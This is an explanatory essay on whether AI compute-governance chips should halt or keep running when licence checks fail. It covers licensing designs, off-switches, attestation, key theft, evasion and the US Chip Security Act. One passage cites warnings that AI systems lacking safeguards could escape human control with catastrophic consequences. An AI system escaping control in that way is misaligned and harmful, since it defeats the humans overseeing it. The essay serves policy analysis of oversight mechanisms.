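# Whether compute governance hardware should fail open or fail closed

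## How a governance chip decides whether to run

A governance chip is hardware in or beside a processor that can verify, limit or block what the processor does, under rules that an outside authority sets. The idea comes from compute governance, a branch of policy that tries to regulate AI through the computers that train and run it. In most proposals, the processor runs only while the chip can confirm that a trusted body has authorised it.

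Sooner or later that confirmation will fail. A thief may have copied a key, the authority may have withdrawn its permission, or a server may be down. The chip then needs a rule for whether to halt the processor, let it keep running, or switch it to a reduced mode. The rule matters more as more machines share it. If every computing device carried such a chip and they all trusted the same key, one failure could affect them all at once.

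*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for targeting hardware. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can restrict who buys advanced chips. Compute is also easier to quantify than an algorithm or a dataset, because one can count the operations a chip performs.

### One check, from power-on to permission

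*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes one such check, called offline licensing. In this scheme, a licence is a small signed file that permits a fixed amount of use. It is hard to fake because only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check.

1. Power comes on, and the chip checks its own firmware, the low-level software that controls the device. This first check has to rest on something whose genuineness the chip simply assumes, the root of trust. On NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre AI processor, the root is a set of keys that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon. The chip loads the firmware only if the manufacturer's signature is valid and the version number is not below a stored minimum, so an owner cannot go back to an older version that has no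 licensing rules.
2. The firmware looks in local memory for a licence. The device ID in the licence must match the chip, the licence number must be higher than any the chip has already used, the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for instance), and the signature must match the regulator's public key.
3. If all of this holds, the chip records the licence as spent, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally.
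4. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends out a request and computes nothing until a valid one arrives.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under a week.

The chip checks a licence against the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware. It checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware against keys in the silicon. This series of signatures is the trust chain. Either the authoriser, meaning the body whose signature on a licence the chip accepts, or the manufacturer could defeat the whole arrangement. Someone who stole the manufacturer's key, for example, could sign firmware that omits the licence check.

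Other designs arrange the parts differently. In Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), the chip generates a fresh random number for each request and the authoriser signs that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes flexHEG, a family of designs in which a separate "guarantee processor" sits inside a tamper-proof enclosure, between the AI chip and the rest of the world, and can enforce a set of rules.

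In attestation, a different kind of check, the device produces a signed statement about its identity, firmware or activity, and another party evaluates it. NVIDIA already offers data-centre customers a free service of this kind, Fleet Intelligence. A small program on the host computer collects measurements from the GPU (the type of processor that does most AI work), signed with a certificate that leads back to NVIDIA's root of trust. A remote NVIDIA service compares the measurements with the values it expects for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail, which appears on the owner's dashboard. The program on the host is read-only, and the published description includes no mechanism for stopping a GPU that fails.

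### What the chip can and cannot detect

A stolen key differs from the other cases because nothing fails at first. A thief with the authoriser's private key can make licences that look authentic, as Petrie warned in a 2024 paper, and these pass every test in step 2. Honest users are affected later, when the authoriser discovers the theft and tries to revoke the key.

The damage from a stolen signing key depends on where the chip stores the matching public key. If it is in the firmware, the manufacturer can presumably ship a signed update with a new one. In Petrie's 2025 design, the public key is part of the circuit, and nobody can change it after manufacture. If the authoriser then stopped issuing licences under the stolen key, honest owners' chips would stop running, while the thief's would continue on forged licences. Petrie's countermeasures aim to prevent this by requiring several parties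 to cooperate to use the keys and by using different keys for different batches of chips.

Revocation is the withdrawal of trust from a key, licence or device before it would have expired. Licensing schemes mostly get the same effect when the regulator stops issuing new licences and the old ones run out. Petrie explains that they work this way because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown location that someone has shielded and disconnected from the internet. The shutdown is delayed, since an owner may have saved up licences. Petrie's earlier paper suggests that regulators could demand attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they grant more.

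An outage also leaves the chip without a message. A short outage need not matter, because the chip can check a licence without a connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that owners can renew licences periodically, over a network or by physical delivery. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. The check fails only when the outage outlasts the licences the owner already has. Petrie lists destroying every copy of the signing keys as an attack that would disable the chips permanently.

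The chip therefore cannot distinguish a revocation from a long outage, because in both cases the meter reaches zero and there is no valid licence in memory. Petrie does not put it this way, but it follows from the design. An authoriser could send a signed refusal, which would give the chip evidence that the licence had been denied, but requests and replies will probably pass through the chip's owner. If the chip treated outages more leniently than refusals, an owner whose application had failed would have an incentive to discard the refusal.

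Better components only slightly improve a chip's ability to determine why its authorisation was not renewed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable real-time clock among the requirements for a guarantee processor. With a clock, the chip can measure how long ago it last verified its authorisation, and designers can allow a grace period after that verification during which the chip runs normally. The chip cannot use the clock to determine why the renewal never came. It can also detect an invalid signature, but the cause could be either a corrupted file or a forgery.

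An honest failure occurs when a device loses verification and its user did not cause the loss to escape the rules. Evasion is the use of a device in breach of the rules its chip is meant to enforce. Choosing a default is difficult partly because any leniency towards honest failures also helps evaders who can imitate one, and any severity towards evaders also harms honest users, such as a hospital with a cut cable.

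### Open, closed and the trouble with "fail-safe"

A chip fails closed if it blocks operation when verification fails, and fails open if it lets operation continue. A third option is a restricted mode, which allows reduced operation. Petrie's 2024 design fails closed. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND that leaves a GPU with an expired licence 1% of its performance, which is a restricted mode close to failing closed. Fleet Intelligence in effect fails open.

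The more familiar word "fail-safe" is best avoided here because it can describe opposite behavior in different trades, depending on the hazard. A fail-safe electric door lock unlocks when the power goes out, so that people aren't trapped in a burning building. (A lock that stays locked is called "fail-secure".) A fail-safe train brake engages when it loses air pressure, so that the train doesn't keep moving with nobody in control. In both cases the equipment fails into what safety engineers call a safe state, a condition that the system can maintain and in which the hazard is absent or tolerable.

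A governance chip may let the processor go on doing something forbidden, or it may stop the processor while somebody depends on it. Calling either behaviour "fail-safe" assumes that the other is more dangerous. For governance chips, "fail open" means that the processor keeps running, just as a valve that fails open lets everything through. The term can be confusing because an open electrical circuit carries no current.

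### Who has proposed such chips, and for which machines

Export control is the most immediate motive. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a smuggled chip works as well as a legal one. A chip that regularly needed new licences would soon be useless to a smuggler, unless he could get them by deception. Petrie's 2024 design serves this purpose and builds on earlier proposals by Aarne and colleagues and by Kulp and colleagues. Bill Foster, a US congressman, proposed in 2025 that chips without a proper export licence should not boot, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

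Others want to limit dangerous training regardless of who does it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set quotas of computing operations and issue licences within those quotas. Governments could then halt large-scale AI development even after the chips are in use, an ability the paper's subtitle calls a "pause button".

A third group focuses on treaties. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that rivals will race ahead if they suspect each other of breaking an agreement, and that hardware able to prove compliance would reduce this pressure. Ansari notes a flexHEG variant in which a licence would need approval from all or a majority of a defined set of governments.

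These purposes favour different defaults. An export-control agency wants to stop particular chips that are in the wrong hands, and would regard a mass halt as an accident. An authority that runs a pause button wants to be able to cause a mass halt, so chips that keep running after licences stop arriving would serve it poorly.

Nearly all of this concerns data-centre AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that these made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. They see this as an advantage because rules for these chips need hardly affect other hardware. Petrie likewise relies on the owners being mostly large companies that can handle reporting requirements.

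If every device carried a governance chip, the owners would include people who have never heard of a licence server, and the devices would include pumps, phones and cars. Because these devices would rely on the same source of trust, they could also suffer what safety engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent components together. An AI laboratory that loses its chips for a day loses a day of training. If the same lapse also stopped the power company and the phones of the engineers who would repair both, the harm would be more serious and harder to undo.

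### What exists at the end of 2026

No one has yet shown publicly that the blocking part works at scale. Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy grades 20 hardware-level governance mechanisms for feasibility. It grades hardware off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. It also lists remote disablement under its lowest grade, "speculative", because many states would not accept another country being able to switch off their computers. The enforcement tools that Ansari considers deployable today are administrative: cloud companies can refuse customers, governments can restrict exports, and developers can report large training runs.

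Ansari based the grades on a review of published literature, so they would not reflect unpublished work inside a chip company. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Petrie was more hopeful in 2024. He thought a firmware-only version could reach existing chips within a year, since public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features, but he conceded that this version would be open to physical attack. For the sturdier hardware version, Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for sufficiently widespread deployment. If the leading firms had started in April 2026, the hardware would be in widespread use by some point between late 2031 and 2034. Until then, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* observes, a significant part of the world's computing power would remain outside any such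 regime.

Newer work has not changed the situation much. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), Ma, Forzani and colleagues designed circuits that slow an AI processor by restricting its memory resources. The circuits cut performance by up to 80% in a simulation of NVIDIA's older A100, but the team did not build a physical chip. They too describe enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals, though they base that judgement on feasibility taxonomies like Ansari's, so it adds little independent support.

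Chip monitoring has spread. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that NVIDIA said at the end of November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence to verify which chips they have and where. NVIDIA said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have cleared for inclusion in the annual US defence bill, would also let the authorities locate exported chips, but would not give them a way to disable any.

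NVIDIA says its GPUs contain no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking technology. Outsiders cannot easily verify this, but the public record does not contradict it. *'Kill switch'* (Sharma, 2026), written in late November, found no widely documented case of a chipmaker acknowledging that it had remotely disabled commercial chips over an export-control violation.

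## The case for halting when trust cannot be verified

An authoriser cannot count on a stop command reaching the chip, so licensing schemes rely on permissions that expire. The main obstacle is the owner, who controls the cables and software that lead to the chip and can discard the command. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes in a footnote that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that runs out unless somebody renews it.

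An owner who wants to keep a chip running has every reason to block an order to stop, but will go to some trouble to deliver a licence to continue. If the chip halts without a licence, the authoriser can stop it by sending nothing, which leaves the owner with no message to block.

The scheme works as an off-switch only if the chip fails closed, meaning that it stops when no licence arrives. If the chip kept running, withholding a licence would achieve nothing, and the authoriser would have to go back to sending commands.

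The argument holds only for chips that somebody must be able to stop against the owner's will, and it does not show which chips those are. It also does not require a complete halt the moment a licence lapses. A chip that ran normally for another week, or slowed until it was useless for training AI models, would still give the authoriser an off-switch, though a slower or weaker one.

### What a lapse can achieve

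*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from running unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The licensor could refuse renewal if, for example, the owner had acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement or the user had refused a legally required check.

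CNAS compares this to the product keys that unlock proprietary software, and notes that some commercial hardware already uses operating licences. The precedent suggests that customers will accept a product that stops when its licence lapses, but it offers little evidence on whether the block would hold against a determined opponent. CNAS warns that commercial versions of the technology usually lack defences against well-resourced attackers with physical access to the hardware.

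Failing closed also gives owners a reason to cooperate with auditors. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that an authoriser could issue new licences only after auditors had received evidence that the chips had followed the rules. An owner who sent no evidence would soon have no working chips. If the chips failed open, the owner could ignore the auditors and keep using them.

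Firmware updates raise a similar problem. Users who benefit from a flaw that lets them escape the rules have no reason to install the fix. The flexHEG designers therefore suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner installed an update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. The authorities could adjust the interval as circumstances changed.

Regulators can withhold licences from a few chips or on a much larger scale. Petrie (2024) describes a regulator who discovers during a random inspection that some chips are missing and stops licensing them. He adds that regulators could delay licences more broadly if very dangerous capabilities appeared in a frontier AI system. In both cases, the regulator does not need to know where the chips are.

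Monitoring for violations and punishing them afterwards fails against two kinds of actor identified in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*: terrorists who are indifferent to punishment, and states powerful enough to resist it. A chip that refuses to run a forbidden workload does not depend on deterrence. Still, the paper treats enforcement as optional and also describes a version of flexHEG that only verifies what chips have done, which would give governments no coercive power that they lack today. FlexHEG's designers evidently do not think that every agreement needs chips that fail closed by default.

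Hardware that fails closed can also help states verify treaties. If a chip cannot run without a licence, a state can show that the chip is idle by proving that it has issued no licence, even if nobody can inspect the chip. This is technically difficult, as the flexHEG designers concede, because proving that something was never issued is harder than proving that it was. Relying on inspectors would be more laborious. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that rival states that did not trust the monitoring of each other's AI chips could, as a last resort, power the chips off or disconnect them and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. Either method would sacrifice the income from running existing AI models.

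### Inside the embedded off-switch

Ansari calls Petrie's 2025 proposal the most detailed design for a hardware kill switch. The design spreads the check over thousands of small circuits across the chip, called security blocks. Each block controls a simple piece of logic the chip needs, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. Each also acts as a dead man's switch, like the pedal that stops a train if the driver releases it.

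A single block works as follows:

1. When power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the logic it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use. In the main design this number is 128 bits long.
3. The chip gathers the nonces from all its blocks, about 10 kilobytes of data, and sends them to the authoriser.
4. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
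5. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds a specified amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts its logic until another licence arrives.

A repeated nonce would let an owner reuse an old licence, but Petrie estimates that even after trillions of licences, a new nonce would have about a 1 in 10<sup>25</sup> chance of matching any earlier one.

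The large number of blocks is meant to reverse the usual odds in computer security, where a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. An attacker would have to overcome blocks throughout the chip without damaging the logic around them. Petrie's main concern is a secret project to unlock 10,000 chips or more with a budget of perhaps a billion dollars. Resisting a government that holds the chips is a more ambitious goal.

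Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100 chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, at roughly four transistors each, and the rest of the block adds little, so Petrie allows 40,000 transistors per block. That comes to 400 million of the chip's 80 billion transistors. Petrie expects more trouble from fitting the blocks into the physical layout, and from data centres that keep their machines off the internet and may not want to send out even 10 kilobytes of random-looking data.

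Since every allowance starts at zero, a chip that briefly loses power can do nothing useful until it receives fresh licences. Old licences won't work because the block now has a different nonce. In Petrie's firmware design, a power cut also erases the rest of the current licence, but the chip can load another from its own memory.

In rough calculations, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each. If all those chips lost power together, the authoriser would have to sign a billion nonces before they could all run again. If the same event also cut off the authoriser, the chips would stay idle after the electricity came back.

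Adding blocks also creates more places where an accidental fault can stop the chip. Petrie relies on the fact that a fault in any part of an AI chip spoils the overall computation. This makes the blocks hard to evade, but it also means that one block failing by accident can spoil the computation. If one block in a million had a defect that left it permanently shut, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks each would have at least one such block. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could prevent legitimate use, and expects the ordinary methods engineers use for other chip components to keep the risk down.

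He also recommends combining blocks that use different kinds of cryptography, so that a single mathematical breakthrough would not unlock the chip. The drawback is that the chip then depends on all of these methods working.

### Lost keys, stolen keys and cut networks

Petrie considers three ways the system around the chip might fail. His remedies are all meant to maintain the supply of valid licences or to block false ones, and none lets a chip run without a licence.

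To guard against the loss of the signing keys, he recommends encrypted backups in several places, strict physical security, and hardware security modules, which are dedicated devices that store keys and sign messages with them. Physical security and the modules would also protect against theft, as would separate keys for each batch of chips and shared signing. He suggests in his 2024 paper that two-thirds of the approved regulators might have to sign. If the network is cut, he relies on licences that stay valid for longer than the repairs take.

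Some of these measures conflict. Every backup of a key is another copy that could be stolen. Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but licensing more likely to stall. If nine regulators shared control and six had to sign, a thief would need six keys, but no new licences could be issued if any four regulators were absent. Longer licences help owners through an outage but delay a deliberate shutdown by the same amount.

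Using a separate key for each batch of chips avoids this conflict. It limits how many chips a thief could unlock with one stolen key and how many would stop for good if somebody destroyed a key. This works only if the keys are truly separate. If the authoriser kept them all in the same building, one fire or burglary could still affect every batch.

Petrie does not estimate how often any of these failures would happen or what a halt would cost. His case for failing closed assumes that competent key management would make long interruptions rare. That is plausible for a few large data centres with professional staff and a well-funded regulator, but it is a much bigger assumption for a system that must serve every computer in the world.

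### Chips that destroy themselves

A lapsed licence does no lasting damage, since a new one makes the chip work again. Some designs respond more drastically if the owner tries to open the hardware.

In a flexHEG device, sensors in the enclosure would detect tampering and trigger a circuit that erases the device's secrets. These include the private key for attestation, so nobody could use the key to make false claims about the chip. The response could also blow many microscopic fuses on the AI chip, making it permanently inoperable. A cruder early version might erase the memory that the chip needs to start up.

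Whether a chip must disable itself when someone tampers with it depends on what its owner has promised. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough to verify past use, because inspectors will see the damage and an owner who wants to keep a secret will be deterred. A promise about future use is harder to secure. An owner who no longer cares about being caught could break open the enclosure, disable the guarantee processor and keep using the chip. The promise is credible only if the chip becomes useless before the owner can do this.

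The flexHEG designers would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. They say little more about this, but the guarantee processor accepts licences and updates from outside, so if it could also blow the fuses, anyone who stole the right keys or found a serious flaw in its firmware might be able to destroy every chip in service. With the two separate, an authoriser can halt chips remotely without being able to destroy them. Even people who favour a closed default therefore want remote shutdowns to be reversible.

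False alarms are still a danger, because a faulty sensor could destroy an honest owner's chip. The flexHEG requirements specify that false positives should be rare but set no maximum rate. Petrie's designs include milder responses to suspicious signals. In the firmware version, a chip whose usage meters gave conflicting readings could discard the rest of its current licence. In the embedded version, a block that detected electrical interference could reset its allowance to zero. An honest owner would then lose some running time and need a new licence, but would keep the chip.

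### Precedents in computer security

Computer security has had a similar rule, called "fail-safe defaults", since at least the 1970s. It treats denying access as the safe default, so a system should allow access only when it finds a reason to.

The main argument for failing closed is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a system refuses access unless it finds permission, a programming error will probably turn away someone who should get in. That person complains, and the programmer fixes the error. If a system grants access unless it finds a reason to refuse, an error will probably let the wrong person in, and people may use the system for years without noticing. Similarly, owners will report a governance chip that stops without cause, but an evader whose chip wrongly keeps running will not report it.

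This is a good reason to prefer a closed default while engineers are still finding the faults in a new system. It is weaker where a wrongful refusal can hurt someone before anyone complains. The rule comes from work on access to stored information, where a wrongful refusal usually just causes a delay. Even there, security specialists counted preventing an authorised person from using a system as a security failure, alongside theft and unauthorised changes.

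NIST's *FIPS PUB 140-3*, the US standard for cryptographic modules, is a more formal precedent. These modules are the hardware or software that encrypts data and signs messages. The standard applies to federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information, and its security requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790 (Federal Register, 2019). Designers must describe each module as a set of states and the transitions between them. Eight states are mandatory, including an error state (Johnston and Fant, 2024, *Designing to FIPS-140*).

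According to Mozilla's *VE 09*, testing notes that seem to follow the previous version of the standard, a module that fails a self-test must enter the error state and report the error. While in that state, it must perform no cryptographic operations and must block all data output. Oracle's *State Diagram* describes one such product, which halts its cryptographic operations after a failed self-test until an operator recovers it, for instance by resetting it.

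There is an established practice of building security hardware that stops when it cannot confirm that it is working properly. The comparison with a governance chip is weaker for two reasons. A cryptographic module enters the error state because it has found something wrong, while a governance chip may halt only because a message has not arrived. And an operator on the spot can reset the module, whereas the owner of a governance chip has to wait for the authoriser. The current standard is also less strict than it might appear, since it includes an optional degraded mode that a module can enter from the error state (atsec, *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)*, 2020).

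### The argument from irreversibility

Supporters of hardware that fails closed can admit that it will sometimes stop honest users. Their best reply is that people can recover from an outage but might not recover from an AI catastrophe.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that AI systems without sufficient safeguards could escape human control entirely, with "catastrophic or even existential consequences". Petrie proposes his off-switch as a response to AI misuse, loss of control, and the gradual disempowerment of humanity. Neither paper explicitly weighs these dangers against the harm from a mistaken halt. But if some of the dangers are permanent, it makes sense to choose a chip that usually switches off when it fails.

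A simple calculation shows what the argument requires. Let *q* be the probability that a failed check is due to evasion rather than an honest failure. Let *r* be the probability that such evasion would lead to a catastrophe that halting the chip would have prevented. If *L* is the loss from the catastrophe and *C* is the cost of the halt, then halting has the lower expected cost when

*q* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

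Suppose, for illustration, that one failed check in a thousand is due to evasion, and that one such evasion in ten thousand would end in catastrophe. The chance that a given failed check would lead to catastrophe is then one in ten million, so halting is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than ten million times as bad as the halt. Human extinction is easily that much worse than an AI laboratory losing a day of work. The answer is less obvious if halts are frequent and affect a country's hospitals and power stations.

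Irreversibility makes the loss, *L*, very large, because it includes everything people would have done afterwards. An irreversible catastrophe may also leave the authoriser no opportunity to investigate and change the rule, as it could after a mistaken halt. This favours halting even when nobody is confident about the probabilities.

The default can also change *q*, because evaders have more reason to fake an honest failure if the chip keeps running afterward. So even a long record of honest failures on chips that halt would not show that failures would stay honest on chips that keep running.

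The weak point is *r*, which nobody can measure reliably. If *L* is large enough, even a tiny *r* can justify almost any shutdown. The flexHEG designers describe all the risks they discuss as speculative to various degrees. They also think restricting small-scale computing is largely futile, because a malicious user could nearly always find a small amount of unrestricted computing power elsewhere. By that reasoning, halting a single phone or hospital pump would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, but halting a cluster of 10,000 AI chips might do a great deal.

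The other premise, that people can recover from an outage, also depends on what the machine is used for. A laboratory can repeat an interrupted training run, but restarting a hospital's equipment does not help a patient who died while it was off.

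## The case for continuing to run

People who want governance chips to fail open can point to hospitals. If a licence expires on the computer inside a CT scanner, the scanner doesn't work any less well, and patients don't need it any less. Halting it would harm them to prevent a misuse that is almost certainly not happening.

In the inequality above, *r*, the chance that halting the device would avert a catastrophe, is practically zero for a single scanner. *C*, the harm caused by the halt, might include somebody's death.

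Failing closed does more harm when many devices depend on one authoriser. Suppose a million devices share an authoriser and evaders hold a thousand of them. If the authoriser goes down for longer than its licences last, a closed default stops the 999,000 devices held by honest users along with the evaders' thousand. An open default keeps them all running, but it also lets the evaders ignore the licensing system at any time, even when the authoriser is working.

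Availability is a weaker argument for continuing to run when the chip has detected a problem, such as altered firmware. A drug pump with altered firmware might give the wrong dose, so a hospital could reasonably want it to stop.

The argument is also weaker for the machines that most proposals target, since patients don't depend on an AI laboratory's training cluster. But data centres also run other people's software, and a hospital may depend on a program that runs on rented chips. A chip that halts when its licence lapses would stop that program too.

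### The off-switch as a target

Any mechanism that can disable a chip gives attackers a target. David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer, made this argument in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025). He called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and noted that NVIDIA's processors are used in systems such as MRI machines, air-traffic radar, and city traffic systems. He argued that good security layers several safeguards so that no single flaw can shut a system down, while a kill switch deliberately creates such a flaw and the owner cannot remove it. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

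Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but preserved the government's access to them through key escrow. Researchers found flaws that could have let outsiders tamper with the system, and public confidence suffered. The comparison is loose, because people worried that Clipper would let somebody read private messages, whereas a kill switch stops the machine. Reber also directs much of his criticism at secret controls, but Petrie published his off-switch design, and anyone who bought such a chip would presumably know that it needed licences.

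However, openness does not remove the single point of failure. If chips halt when their licences run out, an attacker can stop them by keeping the authoriser offline for long enough, without stealing a key. If the chips fail open, the same attack only leaves the authoriser without reports for a while.

This argument goes further than a preference for failing open. A chip that kept running without a licence but obeyed a signed order to stop would still have a kill switch, and anyone who stole the signing key could use it. To satisfy Reber, a chip would need to have no remote means of disabling it.

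NVIDIA's existing chips also have central weaknesses. Someone who stole the key that signs the H100's firmware could presumably write a version that disables the chip, but they would still have to install it on each machine, which is much harder than interrupting one licence service.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest here, because foreign customers may avoid a chip that another government can switch off. At the end of July 2025, a week before Reber's post, China's cyber regulator summoned the company over the H20, a processor NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. NVIDIA denied this and published Reber's post in both English and Chinese, according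 to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

There is no good public evidence that the H20 has a kill switch. But buyers cannot easily prove that a chip lacks one, so they have to plan for the possibility. If the United States required kill switches by law, buyers would know the switches were there, and some countries would probably turn to chips made elsewhere, over which the authoriser would have no influence.

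Some supporters of governance chips share this worry. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers letting two rival blocs build the tamper-proof enclosures for each other's AI chips, but rejects the same arrangement for the guarantee processor, because one bloc could plant a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips. An alternative is to put two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs disagree. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules, but it seems that either could still stop the device by making its own processor disagree.

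### Enforcement outside the chip

A chip that fails open can still be part of a strict system. It sends regular attestations but keeps running whether or not anyone accepts them. If an attestation fails or does not arrive, the authority asks the owner why, allows time for repairs and then sends an inspector. Courts, export agencies or treaty partners deal with owners who have broken the rules.

A missed report is as ambiguous here as it is in a licensing scheme, but because the chip keeps running, the authority can investigate before anyone loses the use of a machine. This could take considerable work. If an authority monitored 100,000 chips and one in a thousand failed to report each week for innocent reasons, it would have 100 such cases to investigate weekly, though most would probably need only a phone call.

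An owner might refuse to answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the authorities could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement could also make the refusal itself a violation, so that inspectors would not have to prove what the owner's chip had been doing.

They would still have to notice it. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for AI work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, namely taps on the network between chips and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies.

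Suppose the owner of 5,000 chips stopped their attestations and used them for forbidden work. If the chips stayed in a registered data centre, its power meters would show more computing than the owner had declared. Inspectors could catch a false declaration by re-running part of the declared work on trusted computers and checking that it accounted for the power used. This would require sensors installed in the building beforehand, protection against tampering, and separate computers that both sides trusted.

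If the owner moved the chips to a secret site, the meters would show only that the chips had stopped running at the old one. Finding them would depend on spies, informers or an inspector who counted the racks. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they work only if somebody involved is willing to talk. Drawing on 18 expert interviews and earlier research, Baker and colleagues expect that violators could probably get round the chip features and external devices until engineers make substantial progress on them.

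Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, chips prove what they have done and governments decide how to respond. In the other kind, the chips themselves enforce a shared set of rules. Either kind could add a discretionary power to stop chips, but a verification-based agreement does not need one.

Letting chips keep running does require records. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to oversee production and keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and relevant data centres. An inspector with a complete register knows which chips should be reporting and can notice when one stops. Without the register, the inspector would not notice a chip that had never reported. Intelligence agencies would search for secret sites and probably pass what they found to the international body, much as they do with nuclear technology. Aarne and Petrie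 accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would escape oversight, and think that ordinary consumer graphics chips could probably be exempt.

Such a register is feasible because it covers so few chips. On the estimate O'Gara and colleagues cite, a register of every chip would be at least 400,000 times as long. No inspectorate could visit every phone that stopped reporting, so if every device carried a governance chip, outside detection would work for data centres and fail almost everywhere else. That may be tolerable, since one phone that stops reporting poses so little danger.

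### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would write a form of detect-and-respond into US law. Bill Huizenga, the Michigan congressman who introduced the act, filed a version of it in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre AI chips. The mechanism would have to verify reliably whether somebody had illegally diverted a chip to a country such as China.

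A location check need not be built into the chip. It could consist of regular audits at the customer's site, or attestations from a reliable company that all the chips were accounted for. A third option is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server by cable. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer than it is. If the chip never answers, this method gives no information about its location.

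The amendment calls for reporting and does not require any chip to stop running. When a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, the final rule may require a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency within the Commerce Department. The rule must take into account reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Under a separate clause, nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require anything that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", though the clause does not ban such requirements. The Secretary would also have to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and could require those that seemed appropriate.

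The amendment is looser than an earlier draft. The version the House Rules Committee (2025) posted in August 2025 would have obliged the Secretary to require a mechanism that allowed location verification, and to impose a notification duty on licensed exporters. In the June 2026 wording, location checks are one option among several, and the rule "may include" a reporting duty. Making the reporting duty optional is a serious weakness, because a failed check is of little use if nobody has to tell the authorities.

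Many of the machines on Reber's list would be unaffected. The amendment excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, and it exempts every chip inside the United States.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate's defence bill also included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that in early December the last of the congressional leaders whose approval the Act needed agreed to put it in the final package. The article cited unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the text had changed little. The Act was not yet law then, but Congress has passed the annual defence bill every year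 for half a century.

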